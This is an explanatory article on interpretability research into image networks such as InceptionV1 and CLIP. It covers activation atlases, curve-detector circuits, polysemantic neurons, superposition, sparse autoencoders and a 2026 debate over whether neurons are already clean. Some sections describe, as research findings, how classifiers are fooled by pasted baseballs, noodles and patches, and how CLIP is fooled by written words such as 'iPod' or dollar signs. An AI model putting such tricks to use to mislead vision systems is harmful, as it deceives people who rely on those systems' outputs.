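where v is the average for the cell and h is the image's activations at one position. This equals the weighted sum h · v multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between the two lists. If v is (1, 0) and n is 2, the activations (10, 10) score 5 instead of 10, while (10, 0) keeps its score of 10. A larger n favours the right combination of neurons more strongly over mere size.

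The team also labelled each cell with the class it most supports. They estimated a cell's support for a class by multiplying each activation by the rate at which the class score changes with it, then adding the products.

In the mixed4c atlas, one corner contains animal heads. Patches of fur appear nearby, followed by legs and feet, then bare ground that gradually turns into beaches and water. The opposite side contains text and people, and fruit lies between the people and the animals. Some paths across the map show changes that are easy to describe, such as from one person to a crowd. But Carter and colleagues traced these paths on the flattened map, and a path that is smooth there may not be smooth in the original 512 dimensions.

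Atlases for different layers show features both separating and combining. Mixed4a has a vague region for mammals, and by mixed4b animals and people have separate regions. Sand and water are separate in mixed4c, where both support the class "sandbar", but some cells in mixed5b show them together. In mixed4d, the cells that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The cells with windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the network seems to distinguish the two vehicles partly by their surroundings. In mixed5b, visualising single neurons produces meaningless collages, but the averaged activations correspond closely to the output classes, which supports the idea that the layer's information lies in combinations of neurons.

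An atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled photographs, and averaging can hide rare ones. The layout also changes with the settings of the mapping program and the size of the grid. Similar features appear in different places in different networks' atlases, so the atlases cannot be compared position by position and add little to the evidence on universality.

*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* tested whether experts agree about what such images show, using a transformer that classifies microscope images of tissue. Four pathologists named the tissue or cancer type in real and generated images, and the study measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa (1 is complete agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance). For nine types of tissue, kappa was 0.75 on real images, 0.58 on atlas images, and 0.31 on images that maximised a class score.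 On atlas images of cancer, kappa was 0.82 for broad groups but only 0.11 for closely related subtypes. The pathologists also found these subtypes hard to separate in real images, so the atlas is not the only cause of the low agreement.

### Associations learned by accident

Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images of dumbbells, and an arm appeared in every one. This was an early sign that these methods could expose a network's mistakes. The arm probably came from the network, because the regulariser only made the images statistically similar to photographs, for instance by keeping neighbouring pixels correlated, and contained no information about arms. However, the images don't show how much the network relied on the arm when classifying. To find out, the team would have had to test the network on photographs of dumbbells alone.

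Carter and colleagues tested the associations they found. They took pairs of similar classes and arranged the images from an atlas by which class each one supported more. For "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the scuba side included something round, shiny and metallic that also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network appeared to be using its locomotive features to recognise air tanks. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", the shark side included a pattern that resembled both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

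This suggested an experiment in which the team pasted a small picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The network's top prediction changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it became "baseball". The team also added noodles to a photograph of a frying pan to make the network classify it as a wok. The noodles had less effect, as expected from the atlas, where the noodle images lay closer to the middle of that comparison.

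They then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two in five photographs, or about half when the team chose the best corner and size for each one. They also pasted in random noise to check whether the patches worked only by covering part of the original object.

Adversarial patches, which a program optimises, fool networks far more reliably than the baseball does. The baseball is more informative about the method, because people chose it after looking at images of the network's features and correctly predicted its effect. The result does not show that atlases find most such mistakes, because Carter and colleagues selected their examples, tested one network, and found that many comparisons gave no useful patch.

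### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

InceptionV1 learned from photographs with category labels, and its training didn't reward neurons for connecting a photograph of a spider with the written word "spider". CLIP learned to match images from the internet with the text that accompanied them. A photograph, a drawing and a written name can all have similar captions, so treating them alike helps the network match images with text. The versions Goh and colleagues studied process images with a ResNet, a convolutional network.

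"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" compared CLIP's Spider-Man neuron with unit 483 of InceptionV1, which responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The Spider-Man neuron responds to all three kinds of image, like the human neuron for Halle Berry, which also fired for sketches of her and for her written name.

These neurons also respond to related things. A neuron for yellow responds to the colour and to the written words "banana" and "lemon". The Donald Trump neuron responds more weakly to Mike Pence, his vice-president. Goh and colleagues sorted about 650 images by hand to study this neuron. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump.

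The team also examined a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%) and another 18% to respond to several unrelated things that each made sense. They could not interpret the remaining 6%. These figures rest on the researchers' own judgement and cover only one layer. The team also had trouble producing readable images for the largest version of CLIP and did not know why.

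Even a complete list of neurons would leave out some of what the network can recognise. OpenAI reports that CLIP often recognised photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but the team found no San Francisco neuron. The information may lie in a combination of neurons or take a more complicated form. Some neurons they found reflected prejudices in the training data, such as a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism.

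The link between pictures and words also makes CLIP easy to fool. If a neuron responds equally to an object and to its name, later parts of the network can't use its activation to distinguish the two. One neuron responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. As The Decoder describes, adding several dollar signs to a picture of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The attack also works without image editing. CLIP classified a real apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod.

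## How can one check that a neuron detects what its image suggests?

Names such as "fur detector" or "Spider-Man neuron" usually come from someone who looked at a set of images and decided what they had in common. Such a name is a hypothesis, and the images that suggested it can't confirm it alone. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested in unusual detail the hypothesis that ten neurons in the mixed3b layer of InceptionV1 respond to curves.

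They chose curves because researchers disagreed about whether neurons detect properties of images that people can describe. Some took this for granted, while others suspected that networks rely on textures or imperceptible patterns and that earlier reports had misread the neurons. Training did not reward the network for finding curves, which are only slightly more complex than the edges that almost everyone agrees networks detect. Curves are also easy to draw, and mixed3b is close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels.

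According to the hypothesis, each neuron responds to curved lines and boundaries at one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels, and responds less as the curve turns away from that orientation. Cammarata and colleagues divide this into four claims:

- Curves themselves cause the response, rather than something that often accompanies them.
- The neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
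- It has no second, unrelated function.
- Together, the ten neurons cover every orientation.

### Optimised images and photographs

The optimised image for each neuron shows a curve at one orientation, which is good evidence for the first claim. Images made with a diversity term also show only curves, so a very different stimulus is unlikely to excite the neuron just as strongly.

The images also show sharply contrasting colours on the two sides of the curve, and short lines that stick out from it at right angles. The name "curve detector" covers neither detail. The team calls the lines "combing" and has no settled explanation for them. Real curves often have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face, but combing could also be a side effect of how the network builds its curve detectors.

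Some neurons respond to different things at lower activations, so the team also sampled photographs from the whole range of activations for one of the ten neurons, unit 379. Its value before the ReLU averages about −200, and it is active in only 11% of cases.

| Value before the ReLU | Typical content of the photographs |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the optimised image |
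| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Straight lines, no arcs, or curves turned by about 45 degrees |
| Strongly negative | Curves turned by more than 45 degrees |

The neuron responds to curves within about 45 degrees of its preferred orientation. Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart, so the ranges of neighbouring detectors would overlap.

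To make the comparison less subjective, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 photographs by hand as "curve", "imperfect curve", "opposing curve" or "unrelated", without seeing the activations. The sample contained equal numbers from each band of activation. The labels matched the activations well, and strong activations reliably came from curves.

However, strong activations are very rare. Most photographs containing a curve activated the neuron weakly or not at all, which the team attributes partly to labelling errors. Counting photographs may also be the wrong measure, because a weak activation has little effect on later layers, so the team weighted each photograph by the size of its activation. If 1,000 photographs each give an activation of 10 and 50 each give 600, the 50 are fewer than 5% of the photographs but contribute 30,000 of the total activation of 40,000, or 75%. By this measure,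 curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's activation.

The remaining 45% were photographs in which the labeller saw no suitable curve. The team attributes these to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake. Labelling was difficult. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could not tell faint curves from illusions.

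Attribution helped with these doubtful cases. The team multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight, then optimised an image for the resulting list of contributions to show which parts of the photograph mattered. Attribution traced unit 379's response to curves, although many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, which might suggest a clock detector. It also revealed faint curves in many photographs labelled "unrelated". This check is less independent than the labelling because its images are made from mixed3a features that the neuron has large weights on, and many of those features are themselves curves.

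### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

Photographs of curves differ in many ways, so the team also varied one property at a time. When they rotated photographs that excited one detector, its response gradually fell and the next detector's rose. Each neuron had a bell-shaped response around its preferred orientation. The ten neurons therefore respond to rotated versions of the same thing, which would be unlikely if one detected clocks and another wheels.

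For finer control, the team wrote a program that draws curves of any orientation and radius, a method borrowed from neuroscience. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The drawings contained no clocks or wheels, so the neurons can respond to a curve without the objects it usually appears in. Changing the colour or filling in the shape changed the activation little.

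The neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and even respond weakly to a straight edge at certain angles. To test whether they respond to any shape with the right orientation, the team drew corners made of two straight lines. A neuron responded somewhat when either line ran along its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole corner resembled that curve. When the team rounded the corners in stages, the highest response rose with each stage, so roundness matters as well as orientation.

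The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the name "curve detector" describes the overall pattern but does not predict the response to every drawing. They also showed that the neurons cover the circle of orientations unevenly, with two large gaps near the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Other neurons in the layer, which respond to curves at two different orientations, partly fill these gaps.

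### Reading the circuit from the weights

Test images cannot rule out that a neuron also responds to something nobody thought to try. The weights determine its response to every possible image, so examining them is another way to check what it detects. Neurons and the weights that connect them form a circuit. The circuit for curve detectors begins with edge filters in the first layer. Later layers combine edges into lines, and lines into small curves. By layer mixed3a, the network has early curve detectors, but these also respond faintly to curves turned by 180 degrees. The curve detectors in mixed3b combine these early detectors with lines and no longer respond to the turned curves.

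A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each early detector to each later one. Olah and colleagues found that if both detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form an arc, with small negative weights or zeros around it. Each piece of curve that the early detector finds along the arc therefore makes the later neuron more active. If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

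A simplified version with five points on the arc computes

z = −1 + Σ (sᵢ − oᵢ)

where sᵢ is the activation of the early detector with the same orientation at point i, and oᵢ that of the opposing one. Suppose an early detector has an activation of 1 for its own kind of curve and 0.2 for the reverse. The right curve then gives 5 × 0.8 − 1 = 3. A flatter curve that matches at only two points gives 0.6, and a line that matches at one gives −0.2. The reversed curve gives −5 × 0.8 − 1 = −5, so the faint response of the early detectors to reversed curves disappears. The values have the same order as the photographs in the table above: good curves, imperfect curves, straight lines and opposing curves.

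Early detectors with a slightly different orientation have larger weights on the side of the arc that they match better. The whole pattern also rotates with the later detector's orientation, so the other nine circuits are approximately rotated copies of the first. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance. It greatly reduces the work, since anyone who understands one circuit largely understands the other nine.

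The weights show no sign of a second major cause of activation, but there could be a minor one, because each neuron also has many small weights whose role nobody understands. The grids are also slightly simplified. The researchers multiplied the weights of the 1 by 1 filters by those of the 5 by 5 filters, ignoring the ReLU between them in this part of InceptionV1.

### Later neurons, a hand-written copy and edits

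The weights in the next layer, mixed4a, are evidence that the network uses the curve detectors' output as information about curves, which the detectors' responses alone would not show. Neurons in mixed4a that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces have weights on the curve detectors, arranged as one would expect.

A neuron's name can also mislead. Unit 406 in the same layer appears to detect upward-facing curves, but puzzlingly it also responds at two other orientations. Photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues think "tilted circle detector" is a better description.

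A more demanding test is to rebuild the neurons from the explanation alone. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, does this for InceptionV1's curve detectors, using weights based on an understanding of the circuit rather than copied from the model. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) reports that a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The result has around 50,000 parameters. The artificial neurons responded much like the originals to drawn curves of many radii and orientations.

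If the explanation had left out an essential step, the copy should have failed this test. Its success shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect drawn curves, though InceptionV1 may do more. The copy works less well than the original on varied colours and textures, so some of the weights that the explanation omits probably help the original find curves in real photographs.

Researchers can also edit the network to test whether it depends on a neuron. In Olah's example, from the circuit for dog heads facing left and right, removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck made the network misclassify animals that faced right. This is stronger evidence than the weights alone, because the explanation predicted which pictures the edit would affect.

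### A car detector

The same approach works for some neurons deeper in the network. One neuron in mixed4c, which responds to cars, has positive weights on window detectors at the top of its grid and on wheel detectors at the bottom, and also receives input from a car body detector. These weights show that the positions of the windows and wheels matter, because wheels above windows would fall where the positive weights are missing. An optimised image may show windows and wheels together without establishing this.

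In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compares optimised images to variable names in a computer program, and weights to the program's code. A picture of a wheel is easier to remember than a unit number and provides some evidence of what the neuron does, but Olah does not treat it as decisive. The explanation of the car detector depends on the names "window" and "wheel" being correct. To check them, a researcher has to examine the weights of the window and wheel detectors, then those of the neurons before them, and so on back to the pixels.

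There is much less evidence for the car detector than for the curve detectors, since nobody has reported a similar series of tests on it. Its circuit is also harder to follow into the next layer, where the network spreads information about cars over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs.

### Labour and selection

Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve detectors in a week, but they spent months on them and concluded that a complete study would fill a book. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, counting each channel as one neuron. By 2020, Olah's team believed they understood about 3,000 of these "quite well", but they had examined most of them far less closely than the curve detectors.

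The team replies that most neurons don't need months of study. They had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, from optimised images and dataset examples, and later tests mostly confirmed what they thought. But this is a single success, with a family of neurons they had picked partly because it was easy to study, so it can't be used to estimate how often a first glance is wrong.

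*A survey on over 300 works about interpretability in deep networks* describes cherry-picking in this field as "common and harmful" and argues against judging methods by their best results. In a network with thousands of neurons and millions of weights, a researcher who searches long enough will find some that fit a simple explanation. People would also expect a vision system to detect curves, so the hypothesis that a neuron detects them was easy to come up with. Explaining behaviour that nobody anticipated may be much harder. The survey recommends testing whether an interpretation helps engineers do something useful, such as making a predictable change to a network by hand or designing a new input that fools it.

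Olah and colleagues argue that claims about small circuits can at least be clearly shown to be wrong, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do. For the curve detectors, so many kinds of evidence agree that selection can hardly explain the result. Selection is a stronger objection to generalising from them to the rest of the network.

### Replication and automation

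*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, one of several later projects on curves, repeated the test with drawn curves, using a sparse autoencoder. Some of the autoencoder's features closely match the known neurons, and the additional curve detectors fill several of the gaps between them. The paper also found that a widely available copy of InceptionV1, converted to a different software library, had small errors in one type of layer. These errors significantly changed the network's behaviour, which makes replication harder, so the paper corrected them before running the tests.

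*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also found a curve circuit in a vision transformer, which doesn't build up its features through convolutional filters. The circuit detects the upper half of a curve. Line detectors combine into a simple curve detector, which then combines with further line detectors into a more complex one, much as in InceptionV1. This extends the evidence for universality beyond convolutional networks, but again only for a simple feature.

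Other researchers have tried to automate the search for circuits. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) removes connections from a network while preserving a chosen filter's activations on selected images. A small circuit that preserves these activations may not be a real unit of the network, because removing connections can make even an untrained network perform a task. The paper's control experiment addresses part of this concern. For a filter that responded to both terriers and metal cylinders, the method found separate circuits for the two kinds of picture. When the researchers split the same pictures randomly into two halves, the two circuits were largely the same.

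The paper also examined a filter in AlexNet that seems to detect concentric circles, and found separate circuits for corners at different angles. This fits the idea that networks build circles from arcs, since a corner partly matches an arc, as the drawings for InceptionV1 had shown. Pruning makes the relevant connections easier to find, but a person still has to work out what they compute.

More recent work questions whether the ten neurons are the right units to study. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used a variant of the sparse autoencoder whose dictionary consists of small groups of directions instead of single ones. How strongly a group activates indicates whether a feature is present, and the position within the group indicates which version. They found that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 all read from one continuous structure representing curves at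 every orientation.

In the simplest case, the network could represent a curve at angle θ with two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. A neuron with preferred angle θₖ could then compute

cos θₖ · cos θ + sin θₖ · sin θ = cos(θ − θₖ)

For a curve at 30 degrees, a detector for 0 degrees would give 0.87, one for 36 degrees would give 0.99, and one for 180 degrees would give −0.87, which the ReLU turns into zero. The real detectors respond to a narrower range of angles. Adding faster waves such as cos 2θ can narrow the response, and Fel and colleagues found such waves.

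On this account, the neurons do detect curves, as Cammarata and colleagues concluded, but each is one readout of a shared representation of orientation. A combination of neurons can therefore represent an angle that falls between the angles two individual neurons detect.

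## Does each neuron in a convolutional network stand for one thing?

*Feature Visualization* optimised several images for unit 55 of mixed4e, a late layer of InceptionV1, using a diversity term to keep them different. The images showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later reported that the neuron responds to the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars, and not to anything that cats and cars have in common.

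Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to things that are unrelated, or at least seem so to the person looking at the images. A neuron that responds to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right isn't polysemantic, because the two are facets of one concept.

Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them could represent any of 25 connections, and the weight alone doesn't show which ones matter. Researchers can't ignore the confusing neurons, either. When DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from trained networks and measured how much performance fell, easily interpretable neurons, such as "cat neurons", were no more important than the confusing ones.

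### Neurons and random directions

If single neurons are the wrong units, other directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons, might be better. A researcher can test whether neurons are special by choosing weights at random, computing the weighted sum of activations for many photographs, and checking whether the highest-scoring photographs have as much in common as those that most activate a single neuron.

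In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions seemed just as meaningful as neurons. In 2017 David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues found that neurons were interpretable more often than random directions. *Feature Visualization* reports both results, which its team found broadly consistent with their own experience that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons. The team hand-picked the random directions it displayed, so those pictures show only that some are interpretable.

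The two studies also measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues judged the photographs by eye, and people are good at finding a theme in any small set of pictures. Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection, which, as *SALVE* explains, measures how well each filter matches a broad set of visual concepts that people have labelled in advance. This method is less subjective, but it can miss a direction that represents a concept outside that set.

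There is reason to expect neurons to be special directions in a layer's activation space, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. If a layer computed only weighted sums, one could rotate its activation space and reverse the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing the output, so no direction would be special. With a ReLU, the rotation can change the output. For example, the ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating that back gives (1, −1). Training may therefore favour features that line up with neurons, but it won't necessarily produce them.

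### Three features in two neurons

Olah and colleagues suggested that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, x₁ and x₂, and has to represent terriers, spaniels and cars. A terrier produces the activations (1, 0), a spaniel (0, 1) and a car (1, 1), so x₁ responds to terriers and cars, and x₂ responds to spaniels and cars. Drawn as arrows, these activations point at 0, 90 and 45 degrees. A plane has room for only two arrows at right angles to each other, so the third has to overlap with at least one of them.

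The next layer can still tell the three apart if its neurons compute

terrier = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

spaniel = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

car = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| Photograph | x₁, x₂ | Terrier | Spaniel | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spaniel | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Terrier and spaniel together | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, two dogs in one photograph produce the same activations as a car, so the arrangement works only if such photographs are rare.

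Overlap is much less of a problem in a large layer. A space with n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In the 512 dimensions of mixed4c, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√512, or 0.04. A neuron that detects one feature then picks up about 4% of another feature's activation, which a slightly negative bias can remove. The errors add up only when many features are active at once.

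If superposition is common, optimised images of single neurons will often mislead. A search that maximises x₁ could produce a terrier or a car. A search that maximises x₁ + x₂ would favour the car, which scores 2, over either dog alone, which scores 1. But the researcher would have to know to try that direction, and *Feature Visualization* acknowledged in 2017 that its team had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions.

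A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose two neurons have to represent only terriers and cars, and a terrier gives activations of (1, 0.5) and a car (0.5, 1). Both neurons respond to both things, although there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes the two ideas and notes that people discussed polysemantic neurons long before deep learning. Neuroscientists were debating them in biological brains in the 1960s.

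### A car among the dog neurons

Olah and colleagues therefore went beyond listing confusing neurons and described a circuit. The car detector in layer mixed4c responds to windows above wheels. They expected the next layer to contain another car detector, but found that the network spread the car feature over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs.

Because the network had a neuron for cars alone and then mixed cars with other things, Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", rather than a by-product of failing to separate cars from dogs. The mixing would free neurons for more important tasks, and a later layer could still tell cars from dogs because the two seldom appear in the same place.

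This argument depends on a later neuron that distinguishes the features, like the "car" neuron in the two-neuron example. Olah and colleagues described how the car feature spreads across neurons, but not how anything recombines it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers might one day "unfold" a network so that each polysemantic neuron became several pure features. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do this. They approximate a layer's activations x as

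x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that item is active, and b is a constant. The dictionary is usually several times larger than the number of neurons. Training needs no labels and minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term rewards accuracy. The second, called an L1 penalty, rewards explaining each input with little total activity, which in practice means few active items.

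If every direction has length 1, the autoencoder can describe the earlier activations (1, 1) in two ways. It can use one unit of "terrier", (1, 0), plus one unit of "spaniel", (0, 1), for a total activity of 2, or 1.41 units of a single item in the direction (0.71, 0.71). Both descriptions are exact, but the single item has the smaller penalty. If the photographs that produce these activations show cars, the single item is a feature that neither neuron represents alone. But if the training photographs often show terriers and spaniels together, the penalty equally favours a "terrier with spaniel" item, even in a network that represents only the two breeds. A dictionary therefore depends on the data and the penalty as well as the network.

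In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers that the 2020 catalogue covers. Their dictionaries had two to eight times as many items as there were neurons. Gorton sampled activations at ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring those with large activations because most of an image, such as its background, produces small ones.

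Besides finding additional curve detectors, the autoencoders split several neurons into parts that were easier to interpret. The catalogue had no category for unit 44 of the second layer. Gorton's autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabor patterns. Unit 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side. An autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector at the same angle.

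The most detailed example is unit 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. Three dictionary items accounted for most of its response: one for each curve, and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the double item was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with heavier L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the double item's maximum activation fell and the two single-curve items' maximum activations rose. This fits the suspicion, but it also shows that the number of things the neuron is found to detect depends on the penalty the researcher chooses.

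Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and defends its examples as individual cases, not as a systematic result. The main experiments in mixed3a and mixed3b covered only one of the parallel filter sizes, on the assumption that each feature would stay within one size. A later test on all of mixed3b contradicted this assumption. Even the most concentrated dictionary item had only about 80% of its positive weights on the 5 by 5 filters, so dictionaries for a single filter size miss some features.

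### Optimised images for dictionary items

Gorton also optimised images for dictionary items and set them beside photographs from ten bands of activation.

For a dictionary item, the researcher can maximise either the encoder's output fᵢ or the activity along the direction dᵢ, and the two can produce different images. In the layer with two neurons, the terrier's direction is (1, 0), so an image that maximises activity along it could show a car. An encoder for terriers has to compute something like max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is zero for a car. Maximising the encoder's output therefore rules out the car image, which maximising the neuron or the direction would allow.

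*SALVE* (2025) used this method on ResNet-18, a convolutional network that its author had fine-tuned on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. For an item associated with golf balls, the optimisation started from noise, produced circular shapes, and ended with objects that had a golf ball's dimpled surface. The paper also tested items by editing the classifier's weights. Each weight w from neuron j to a class became

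w · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

where cⱼ is the item's weight on that neuron and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppressing the "church" item this way reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other classes. Suppressing a "tower" item, which was active for both churches and old column-shaped petrol pumps, lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected, probably because churches have other recognisable features, such as stained glass.

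These edits are better evidence than the pictures that the items matter to the network. They are weaker evidence about superposition, because Imagenette has ten classes and the layer has 512 channels, so the network had enough neurons for the classes. In 2026 Zhou and colleagues applied their diffusion method to items from a much larger vision model. Other researchers interpret items without optimising an image. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an autoencoder on the last stage of ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, and interpreted the items from the image patches that activated them most.

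### A second look at the cat and car neuron

Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, found the car circuit with Olah in 2019. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread it. The essay, which he presents as a working hypothesis, holds that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that researchers can study most neurons directly, without first training a second network to separate them.

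Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay, describes the new reading of unit 55, in which the neuron detects a V shape. In this reading, pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat excite it, while round things such as round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. According to Cammarata, the earlier images contained whiskers and fur because ImageNet is full of cats and dogs and the search took shortcuts through features the network had learned from them.

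He reached this interpretation by adjusting the regularisation so that the optimised images activated the network along paths like those of real photographs, and by examining what suppressed the neuron as well as what excited it. Looking at both extremes is a clear improvement, because if round shapes consistently suppress the neuron, a V shape explains both the excitation and the suppression, whereas "cats and cars" explains only the excitation.

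The change in regularisation is weaker evidence. Stronger constraints can remove real causes of activation along with the noise, so an image without whiskers doesn't show that whiskers have no effect. The hypothesis also has to explain the furry legs that Olah and colleagues listed. It is easy to test, though. If it is right, drawings of plain Vs at many angles and sizes should excite the neuron strongly, and making cat faces rounder should weaken its response.

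Cammarata's objection to the car circuit is that no later neuron uses the combination in which the network had supposedly stored the car. Leiphone reports that his team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and cut connections one at a time. They concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera with its two sides symmetrical. Information about a car passes through them to later circuits for both cars and dogs. Dogs filled the old images because the training data contained far more dogs than cars, so the search kept ending at a dog.

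This addresses the step that the 2020 argument left open, and cutting connections tests that step more directly than an image could. Cammarata adds that this was the only circuit of its kind that he ever saw or that he and Olah published. If he is right about this circuit, the case for superposition in InceptionV1 loses its main direct evidence, though superposition could still be present.

### Why the late layers looked incoherent

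The last module of InceptionV1 had seemed even worse than unit 55, with almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow", and weak visualisation tools that made the result look more confused than it was. He trained new versions with changes that researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. With the same amount of training data and the same network size, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easily interpretable.

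This comparison is useful because the size and the data are held fixed. If a shortage of neurons had forced the original network to mix unrelated things, the improved versions should have had the same shortage. However, the last layer is a favourable place to look for neurons that stand for one thing. InceptionV1's last module has 1,024 channels and the network is trained to separate 1,000 classes, so there is roughly one neuron for each class. Middle layers may have to represent many more features than they have neurons. Cammarata reports that the improved network is broadly interpretable in the middle layers too, but gives the 99% to 100% figure only for the last layer.

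He also varied the number of neurons, using versions of the network that differed in size by a factor of 300. Smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, and larger networks had neurons for particular kinds. In a more extreme test described by Leiphone, he cut mixed3b, a layer that information cannot bypass, from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network. One of the ten responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten former curve detectors, and two responded to circles, whereas superposition would predict neurons with jumbled meanings.

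These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that networks mix unrelated features whenever they run short of neurons. But the example with two neurons shows that superposition is useful only for features that rarely occur together. Curves, circles and edges appear together in most photographs, so merging similar ones may work better in an early layer. Rare features that never appear together, such as particular objects, would provide a stronger test of the idea.

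Cammarata calls his alternative explanation "recursive generalization": a neuron at first responds to one thing and, during training, extends step by step to related things. In an example from Leiphone, a neuron first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow things, round objects, dogs in flower fields, and finally broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli might call the neuron polysemantic.

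A long enough chain of intermediate steps can connect almost any two things, so the explanation is convincing only if those steps occurred, in that order, while the network was learning. Researchers can check this by saving copies of a network during training. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, followed the least interpretable neurons he could find, and reports that they grew into "reasonable, adjacent territory".

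### What counts as interpretable

The 99% to 100% figure depends on what counts as an interpretable neuron. Leiphone explains that Cammarata calls a neuron "clean" if its behaviour is organised coherently, in a way a person can follow, even if it does more than one thing. A neuron that responds to both rapeseed and broccoli could meet that standard but fail the one that Olah and colleagues had used for unit 55.

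Cammarata warns that, in language models, the share of neurons that stand for one thing depends on how weak an activation still counts and on what one regards as "one thing". In his experience, including weaker activations usually adds related meanings. This is not true of every vision neuron. For example, the ResNet-50 neuron whose response changes from skiing to dog-like animals as its activation weakens would look like a snow detector if only strong activations counted.

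Findings about sparse autoencoders also conflict directly. Gorton found that dictionary items were more specific than the neurons they came from. According to Leiphone, Cammarata found that the items responded several times more broadly, which suggests that some of the features were products of the autoencoder, not of the network. The "terrier with spaniel" item shows how that could happen. Both claims can be tested by measurement, so a comparison on the same layer, with the same range of activations, could settle which result is more typical.

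### The critics

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary based on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, relays several objections to the post. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch and thinks it leaves the underlying problems as difficult as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the post gives outsiders an unrealistic impression of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting, but not a significant change to the overall state of interpretability.

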